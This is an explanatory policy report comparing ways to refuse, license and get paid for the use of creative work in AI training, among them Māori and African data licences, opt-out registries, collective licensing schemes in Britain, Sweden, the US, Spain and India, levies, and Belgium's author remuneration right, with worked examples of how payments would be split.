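Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster and technology organisation that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. By 2017, it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews, and it used Māori speech to build transcription and pronunciation tools (Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*). It decided against an open licence because colonisation had left Māori with fewer means to benefit from open resources. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* argues that simply opening access would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally".

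Kaitiakitanga means guardianship. Under the terms for Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media is the guardian of the recordings that users share. It may use them to improve its own speech models, but only for purposes that fit Māori protocols and help to revitalise, preserve and promote the language. For Kaituhi, its transcription service, whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian. The licence forbids customers to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. According to Kukutai (2024) in *Science*, the licence for the underlying speech software also prohibits surveillance and tracking.

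The licence therefore leaves most decisions about shared data to a Māori organisation, which can consider whether a proposed use would help the language. This is more flexible than a yes or no in robots.txt. But Te Hiku's five tribes are only some of the people who speak Māori, and others might prefer to let large AI companies use their language so that mainstream products work in it. People who upload recordings to Kaituhi keep guardianship of them, which partly answers this objection.

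Te Hiku can enforce the terms most easily against its own users, who need its service and can lose access to it. It could also sue them for breach of contract. Someone who never accepted the terms is much harder to stop. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech model, on audio from the internet that included 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's licence could not stop OpenAI from using recordings that other people had put online. New Zealand law recognises the language as a taonga, or treasure, but that alone does not give Te Hiku a claim against a developer abroad.

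### The Nwulite Obodo licence

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, developed at the University of Pretoria's Data Science Law Lab, sets different terms for African-language data depending on where the user is based. People in African and other developing countries receive broad permission to use and adapt a dataset. Those in richer countries must agree on a benefit to give in return, which may be money or something else useful to the community.

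The organisation that releases the dataset chooses the licence and negotiates the benefits. This works well if that organisation represents the speakers, but a university team that recorded them might have other priorities. The licence also allows use by default, so it suits a community that wants its language used but does not want foreign companies to take all the profit. Te Hiku's terms better suit a community that wants to decide who may build language tools at all.

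Conditions based on location are hard to enforce. A large company could work through a local partner, or buy a start-up that already has the data. Anyone who gets the files from a third party may never have agreed to the terms, and copyright may protect little more than the selection and arrangement of the data. To enforce the licence, a community would have to pay for a lawsuit, possibly in another country. No court appears to have ruled on either licence.

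The radio archive in the constructed examples may benefit more from controlling its files than from any particular licence. It can keep unpublished tapes offline, or let researchers hear them only after signing an agreement, without proving that it owns the rights. These restrictions would reduce the archive's benefit to the public, and they could do little about recordings it has already shared.

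### What would work for AI training?

The single-refusal schemes all depend on something that companies can match. The table compares them with the fingerprint registry proposed for the EU.

| Scheme | What a refusal is attached to | How a company finds it | How people notice a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Call | A phone number | Compares two lists of numbers | The phone rings |
| Global Privacy Control | A browser | Reads the signal in each request | By testing the site |
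| California's DROP | A person's details | Compares hashes with its records | Mostly through audits and regulators |
| Proposed EU registry | A work | Compares fingerprints of collected files | Rarely, unless the developer discloses its data |

Matching a work is much harder than matching a phone number. A telemarketer must know the number to make the call, so it can always check the list, but a developer may have only an uncredited copy of a drawing. The illustrator would also need 400 registrations instead of one, and it would be harder to prove that the drawings are hers than to prove that a phone is hers, which she could do by calling from it.

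A scheme modelled on DROP would let the illustrator register her name, signature and website once to refuse training on everything she has made. This would help with pictures that have a credit in the caption. But DROP applies to data brokers, who already organise their records by person, while a training set is usually a collection of files and web addresses. The developer would still miss uncredited copies and might exclude work by another artist with the same name.

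A work can also have several owners who disagree, a problem that did not arise with Do Not Call. If a songwriter refuses and the publisher agrees, a registry needs a rule for whose answer counts. Letting any refusal prevail protects the songwriter, but it also lets one minor contributor block a deal everyone else wants.

A developer would also have to check the list before each training run, whereas a telemarketer that checks a month late can still stop calling, and a broker can delete a record. Regulators would need to see the developer's data because the illustrator, unlike someone who receives an unwanted call, gets no signal that a refusal has been ignored. California's planned audits are therefore a better model for AI training than the FTC's complaint forms.

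The legal duty would be much easier to copy. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control send nearly identical signals, but only Global Privacy Control has led to million-dollar penalties. A legislature could likewise require developers to obey a common training opt-out and let people claim a fixed sum from those that ignore it. Reputable companies would probably comply, since most of their training crawlers already obey robots.txt. Anonymous scrapers would be as hard to catch as illegal robocallers, but a law could also require developers to check for refusals in any dataset they get from others.

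## What would collective licensing of AI training change?

Collective licensing could pay many rights holders who are too small to get their own deals, though probably not much each. Some versions would also take away their right to refuse. The licences on sale in late 2026 are voluntary and have few known buyers, while governments and scholars have proposed stronger schemes that would cover people who never signed up.

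### Four designs

The designs differ most in how they treat someone who takes no action. Suppose the illustrator from the constructed examples has never heard of any scheme. Under a voluntary licence, her drawings stay out of the deal and she earns nothing. Under an extended licence, developers may use them, the collecting body owes her money, and she can withdraw. Under a compulsory licence, she cannot withdraw. Under a levy, developers also pay without asking her, but the money may go to a fund for artists in general.

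The fourth design, a payment right that authors cannot sign away, applies to authors who have transferred their rights. A publisher can still sell or refuse a licence, but the author is entitled to a separate payment if it sells one.

| Design | Who is covered without acting? | Who may refuse? | Who sets the price? | Who is paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Usually nobody | Every rights holder | The collective body and the developer | Participants |
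| Extended licence | Non-members with the same kind of work | Anyone who withdraws | The collective body and the developer | Members, and non-members whom the body can find |
| Compulsory licence or levy | Everyone the law includes | Nobody | The state, or a body it appoints | Owners who claim, or a fund for creators |
| Payment right that authors cannot sign away | Authors who transferred their rights | Whoever now holds the rights | Usually a collecting society and the developer | Authors and performers |

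### Voluntary licences in Britain, Sweden and the United States

The Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses the copying of books and magazines in Britain, first planned to offer an AI training licence in the third quarter of 2025. The agency said this would particularly help publishers and authors who cannot negotiate their own deals. Its general counsel, Serena Dederding, told a UK Parliament committee that the licence would cover only text. Developers could use the text for training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and looking up material to answer questions.

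Publishers could first sign up in March 2026. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that they must opt in and then supply the content they want to license. The agency has built an online store where paying developers can collect this content, which saves them from crawling and cleaning thousands of websites. Publishers of any size can join, and the law firm Wiggin notes that they can still make direct deals.

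Tom West runs Publishers' Licensing Services, the non-profit leading the scheme. He expects developers to buy licences because more sites are blocking crawlers, lawsuits are multiplying, and models need human writing. His best argument is that developers would otherwise have to license niche material from many small publishers. That argument is weaker for pages a developer can already find in Common Crawl. The agency was in early talks with AI companies in March, and no buyer or payment appears to have become public since.

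Sweden's music society, Stim, signed its first AI licence in September 2025 with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets users make covers and AI-generated songs, as Desmarais (2025) reports in *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*. According to Music Business Worldwide, Stim began with two start-ups and "a deliberately limited repertoire". The other start-up, Sureel, supplies software meant to trace which songs influenced an output, so that Stim can share out the money.

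In May 2026, Stim's members voted to create a separate category of AI rights. Stim (2026) explains that it has represented all its members in this category since 1 June, unless they exclude it. But it licenses only songs that a member has individually approved. A songwriter who does nothing therefore stays out of AI licences while Stim continues to monitor her rights. This works well for songwriters who refuse, but one who wants to license 300 songs has to approve each of them, and she earns nothing from AI licences for any she doesn't get round to approving.

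In the United States, the group behind Really Simple Licensing (RSL) offers a way for sites to set conditions for training or for use in answers, in a file linked from robots.txt. Supertab (2025) already sells a service that sets up this file for media companies. The file cannot make a developer pay, so the group also set up a collective to negotiate terms. It renamed this body the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026.

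More than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms took part in the November launch, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). The first buyer is Yahoo, for its AI search tool Scout. Yahoo pays a single fee, tied to revenue, for the whole collection, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, declined to disclose the amount.

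The Yahoo deal is good evidence that a large company will buy from a collective that accepts small publishers, but weak evidence about licensing for training, because Yahoo is paying for content that Scout uses in its answers. On the day of the launch, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15–35% of AI companies' revenue. That figure comes from an economic model, and no developer is known to have agreed to pay that much.

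None of the three organisations appears to have published what an individual songwriter, author or small publisher has earned.

### Spain's withdrawn extended licence

Voluntary schemes can license only the works of people who join. In November 2024, Spain's culture ministry proposed a draft decree on extended collective licences, which also cover non-members, for training general-purpose AI models. A collecting society would have negotiated the price with the developer, and non-members who objected would have had to opt out.

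EU law allows such licences under several conditions. The society must represent enough rights holders of the relevant kind, treat non-members equally, publicise the scheme, and let rights holders withdraw easily at any time. The licence must also cover a field in which asking each owner individually would be impractical. Training on millions of works could plausibly meet that last condition, but the others are harder to meet. A society for authors of printed books may represent few bloggers.

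Groups of illustrators, writers, translators and voice actors opposed the draft. They wanted developers to ask first, and objected that a society they had never joined could license their work. Many feared they would receive very little for material that AI companies could use to compete with them. Withdrawing would have had limited effect on models already trained on their work.

The ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025, and Spain does not appear to have proposed a replacement. Where EU law requires a licence for the illustrator's work, a developer must ask her or do without it. Under the decree, if she had stayed silent, the developer could have got the licence from the society instead. The decree's supporters could fairly point out that her refusal has little effect now, and that she would at least have gained a claim to money.

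Norway has applied extended licensing to old library books, and few rights holders have withdrawn. In Spain, most opponents of AI licensing were working professionals who objected to a product that might replace them, so Norway's experience is weak evidence of how many would have left an AI scheme.

### India's mandatory licence and the ANI ruling

In December 2025, an Indian government committee went further than Spain had, proposing a mandatory blanket licence in a working paper subtitled "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment". According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, developers would owe royalties set under the law, and the committee rejected a free exception for commercial text and data mining.

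The scheme would work in this order:

1. A developer trains on any work to which it has lawful access, without asking the owner.
2. It owes nothing until it launches a commercial product, as the Lokmat Times reports. A government-appointed committee sets the rate.
3. It pays a new non-profit body, which collects for members and non-members alike.
4. The money goes to the rights holders.

Publishers would have no opt-out for content freely available online, according to LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025). An owner who wanted to keep a work out of training would have to keep it off the open web. An illustrator who finds clients through her online portfolio would lose that way of finding them if she took it down.

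The proposal is not law. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* notes that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, dissented from within the committee and asked for an exception with an opt-out. This reverses the usual positions, because the industry side wanted to let owners refuse and the committee's majority did not. With an opt-out, developers would lose access to some works but pay no royalties.

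A Delhi High Court ruling in July 2026 made the proposal more necessary for rights holders but also harder to defend. The news agency ANI had asked the court to stop OpenAI from using its articles while their lawsuit continues. Justice Amit Bansal refused, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The judge provisionally found that OpenAI's training fell within fair dealing, India's list of permitted uses. If that finding stands, developers in OpenAI's position will need no licence unless India changes its law.

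The judge also said that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if developers needed licences from multiple sources. This is a strong objection to thousands of separate negotiations but a weaker one to a single blanket licence, which is meant to avoid them. The ruling is provisional, and ANI has appealed, arguing that fair dealing does not permit commercial use on this scale. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports that the appeal judges listed the next hearing for 5 December.

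### Senftleben's levy

In a 2023 article, *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, Martin Senftleben, whose objections to the EU opt-out appear earlier, proposed a levy on companies that offer systems able to produce literary and artistic works, because those systems can take work away from human authors. Collecting societies would receive the money and spend it through social and cultural funds that improve authors' working and living conditions. Developers would not have to ask permission or identify the works they used.

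With a levy on the finished product, nobody has to prove that a model trained on a particular novel, and a company cannot avoid paying by training in another country. The levy also suits people whose work reached the training set through uncredited copies, because it does not depend on tracing those copies.

But a fund has to choose whom to help. A fund with $90 million a year could give $5,000 grants to 18,000 people, less than 1% of a population of 2 million authors. A committee might choose them by need or promise, which could be better than rewarding the most famous, but most authors whose work trained the models would still receive nothing. The radio archive might do well if the fund supported small languages. A blogger who doesn't think of herself as an author would probably never apply.

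### A payment that authors cannot sign away

Most of these schemes pay rights holders, who may not be the people who made the work. Elena Izyumenko, a law professor in Amsterdam, argues that lobbyists and politicians invoke creators' human rights to defend payments that may go to publishers, labels and studios. The UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights protects the interests of a work's author, so in her view a fee paid to a company does not by itself fulfil the author's right. Rijo (2026) summarises her argument in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

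Belgium has tried to solve this problem for streaming. Under a 2022 law, an actor who has signed her rights over to a film producer keeps a right to payment from the streaming service that shows the film. She cannot waive or transfer this right, and she exercises it through a collecting society. The law also applies to platforms where users upload content. Subsidiaries of Google, Spotify, Meta and the three largest record companies are challenging the law, along with the Belgian service Streamz.

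On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice that EU law does not in principle prevent such a right. The press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), lists the limits he would impose:

- Authors and performers must remain able to authorise the use for free.
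- Platforms with user uploads owe the payment only for content they have permission to show. They must block the rest, so the law cannot also charge them for it.
- The law must prevent a service from paying twice for the same use, for example when the producer's fee already includes the performer's share.
- The total payment must remain appropriate and proportionate.

He finds that the Belgian mechanism conflicts with the freedom to provide services to the extent that it prevents one society from licensing works for several countries, including Belgium. A streaming service might then need a separate Belgian licence.

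The same law lets press publishers negotiate with online services under the supervision of a public authority. Szpunar accepts this too, provided that publishers can refuse permission or give it for free, and neither side has to sign a contract. In his view, EU countries could therefore use this mechanism to help small publishers negotiate, but not to force a deal.

The judges have yet to rule, and the case is not about AI training, but it suggests that EU countries have room for a similar payment right for AI training. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, also considers the Belgian type of right lawful in its opinion *The Validity of the Residual Right of Remuneration*. Whatever the judges decide, the ruling will matter outside Belgium because other EU countries have comparable systems, according to Preiss and Newman's *Streaming platforms seek EU court guidance on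 Belgian copyright rules* (2026).

For training, such a right would help the novelist most. If her publisher licensed her ten books to a developer, she would receive a payment whatever her contract said. The developer would probably offer the publisher less as a result, so much of her gain would come out of the publisher's fee. A law modelled on Belgium's might give her nothing if the developer relied on the EU's text and data mining exception, because there would be no licence to trigger the payment. The freedom to give permission for free could also become a loophole if publishers pressed new authors to use it.

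### How to divide $100 million

Suppose a scheme collects $100 million a year for 2 million authors and spends 10% on its own costs. That leaves $90 million, or $45 per author if split equally. If the top 1% of authors receive half, those 20,000 get $2,250 each and the other 1,980,000 get about $23 each.

That change of rule reduces the ordinary author's payment as much as halving the developer's fee would. To bring her back to $45 under the new rule, the scheme would have to collect about $198 million. A higher fee can therefore leave most authors no better off if negotiators also accept a more unequal split.

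The table adds three further rules, each applied to the version in which the top 1% receive half.

| Sharing rule | Each of the top 20,000 | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $45 | $45 |
| Top 1% receive half | $2,250 | $23 |
| As above, with a cap of $1,000 a person | $1,000 | $35 |
| As above without the cap, but publishers take half of every payment | $1,125 | $11 |
| As above without the cap or publishers, but half of the others never claim, and claimants share their money in proportion | $3,000 | $30 if they claim, nothing if they don't |

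The last row resembles how America's Mechanical Licensing Collective plans to distribute unclaimed royalties. The top 1% would receive two thirds of the money, even though nobody had voted to give them more.

Equal shares are not obviously fair either. A novelist with ten books would earn the same as someone who had published one short poem. The rule also encourages fraud, because a person who registered 1,000 invented authors would collect $45,000.

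The alternatives all need a measure of use, and training does not provide an obvious one. A radio station plays a hit more often than an obscure song, but a developer may train on both the same number of times. Paying by the word would favour newspapers over poets, and paying by sales would favour people whose work already sells well. Software such as Sureel's is meant to trace an output back to the songs that shaped it. This would be the closest equivalent to counting plays, but a songwriter has no simple way to check the result.

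The Internet Licensing Collective counts use in answers instead. Under its rules, payment depends on how much of a publisher's content the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. Content used to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results credited to the Associated Press, according to an example quoted by Deck (2026) in a Nieman Lab post on the Yahoo deal. This is sensible for a search tool, but a training licence with the same rule would pay nothing for a radio archive used to teach a model a language if the archive never appeared as a source.

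### Giving up the right to refuse

The most serious objection to compulsory licences and levies is that money does not satisfy people who don't want to take part. A writer may object to AI on principle, and an illustrator may not want to help build a product that imitates her style. The newspaper group would lose its ability to hold out for a higher price than the state has set.

Supporters can reply that the people who can refuse effectively are already mainly those with their own websites and lawyers, so a compulsory licence would take little from the illustrator and give her some income. She does have little bargaining power, but the argument is less convincing as a reason to abolish the right to refuse, since a better registry or a duty to check for opt-outs might make her refusal effective. Organisations such as the Human Consent Foundation (formerly RSL Media) are trying the registry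 approach. The foundation's free registry lets people allow, limit or prohibit AI uses of their work, but does not sell licences.

A scheme could also pay rights holders by default and let them withdraw, as extended licences do. Developers would lose little if few people left, while many withdrawals would be good evidence that the price was too low or that people objected to the use itself. India's model would not produce this evidence because it doesn't let rights holders withdraw.

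The small size of the payments is a weaker objection. Authors campaigned for thirty years for Britain's public lending right, which pays most recipients less than £100. Still, an extra $23 a year will not support a writer, and a scheme that paid 2 million authors $1,000 each would have to collect about $2.2 billion. The greater danger is that a small payment might settle the legal question. A developer that pays $45 for permission it would otherwise have needed to negotiate has made a good bargain, so authors should care how long the licence lasts and whether it also covers past copying.

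### Finding and representing the people who are owed

In the example, the scheme's running costs come to $5 per author. That pays for ten minutes of work by someone earning $30 an hour, which is hardly enough time to identify the owner of one uncredited drawing. Voluntary schemes largely avoid this problem because publishers supply the works along with their details. A scheme that covers everyone cannot avoid it, so its promise to non-members may be worth little without fingerprinting and a law requiring developers to report their sources.

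Senftleben's levy needs less information because it does not match payments to works. The choice is partly about whether paying the right people, rather than a broader group of creators, is worth the higher cost.

Whoever runs the scheme also decides how to split the money, and the existing bodies represent some groups better than others. Four publishers' associations own and direct Publishers' Licensing Services, though the authors' collecting society is involved in its AI scheme. The Internet Licensing Collective describes itself as "publisher-led". Publishers have good reason to seek a high fee from developers, but they have a conflict of interest when they decide the authors' share. Stim did better by putting its AI rules to a vote at its general meeting, although people outside the society had no vote.

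A law could reduce these conflicts by fixing the author's share, requiring the body to publish payments by size, and reserving board seats for people who represent non-members. Competition authorities would also have to monitor the price, as they do with music societies.

Bloggers and foreign authors are the hardest to include. The Internet Licensing Collective says it is open to publishers of all sizes, so a blogger with her own website may be able to join. If she writes on a platform, the platform could join and keep the money unless its terms of service said otherwise. Britain's licence is aimed at publishers and covers only text, so it excludes the illustrator's pictures and the radio archive's recordings.

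Collecting societies in different countries could cover foreign authors through agreements with each other, as they do in music, but this requires a society in each country. A novelist in a country without one would depend on a foreign society to find her, and the archive's callers and presenters may have no society anywhere. Under India's plan to collect for non-members, people like them would at least be owed money, but someone would have to tell them about it in a language they read.

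### What small AI developers would pay

A flat fee would favour the largest AI companies. A licence priced at $10 million a year would barely affect a company with $20 billion in revenue, but a start-up with $2 million in revenue could not afford it. If the fee were 2% of revenue instead, the large company would pay $400 million and the start-up $40,000.

Both the American collective and the Indian committee have tried to avoid the first outcome. Leeds told Guaglione that the percentage itself rises as a licensee's revenue grows, so that "entrants can come in". Under India's plan, a start-up would owe nothing while it was developing its product. Either arrangement could be cheaper for small developers than the present market, where the best news archives sell for tens of millions of dollars a year.

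A share of revenue is harder to calculate for a company that sells many things. If Google uses a model to improve its search results, Google and the collecting body have to agree on how much of Google's advertising income the model produced. Google would have good reason to choose a low figure, and the collecting body would need access to Google's accounts to dispute it.

Free models create another gap. A university that gives its model away earns no revenue from it and would owe nothing, which is reasonable for research. But a company could build a profitable product on that model. To collect from that company, the scheme would have to charge whoever sells the product, even if someone else trained the model.
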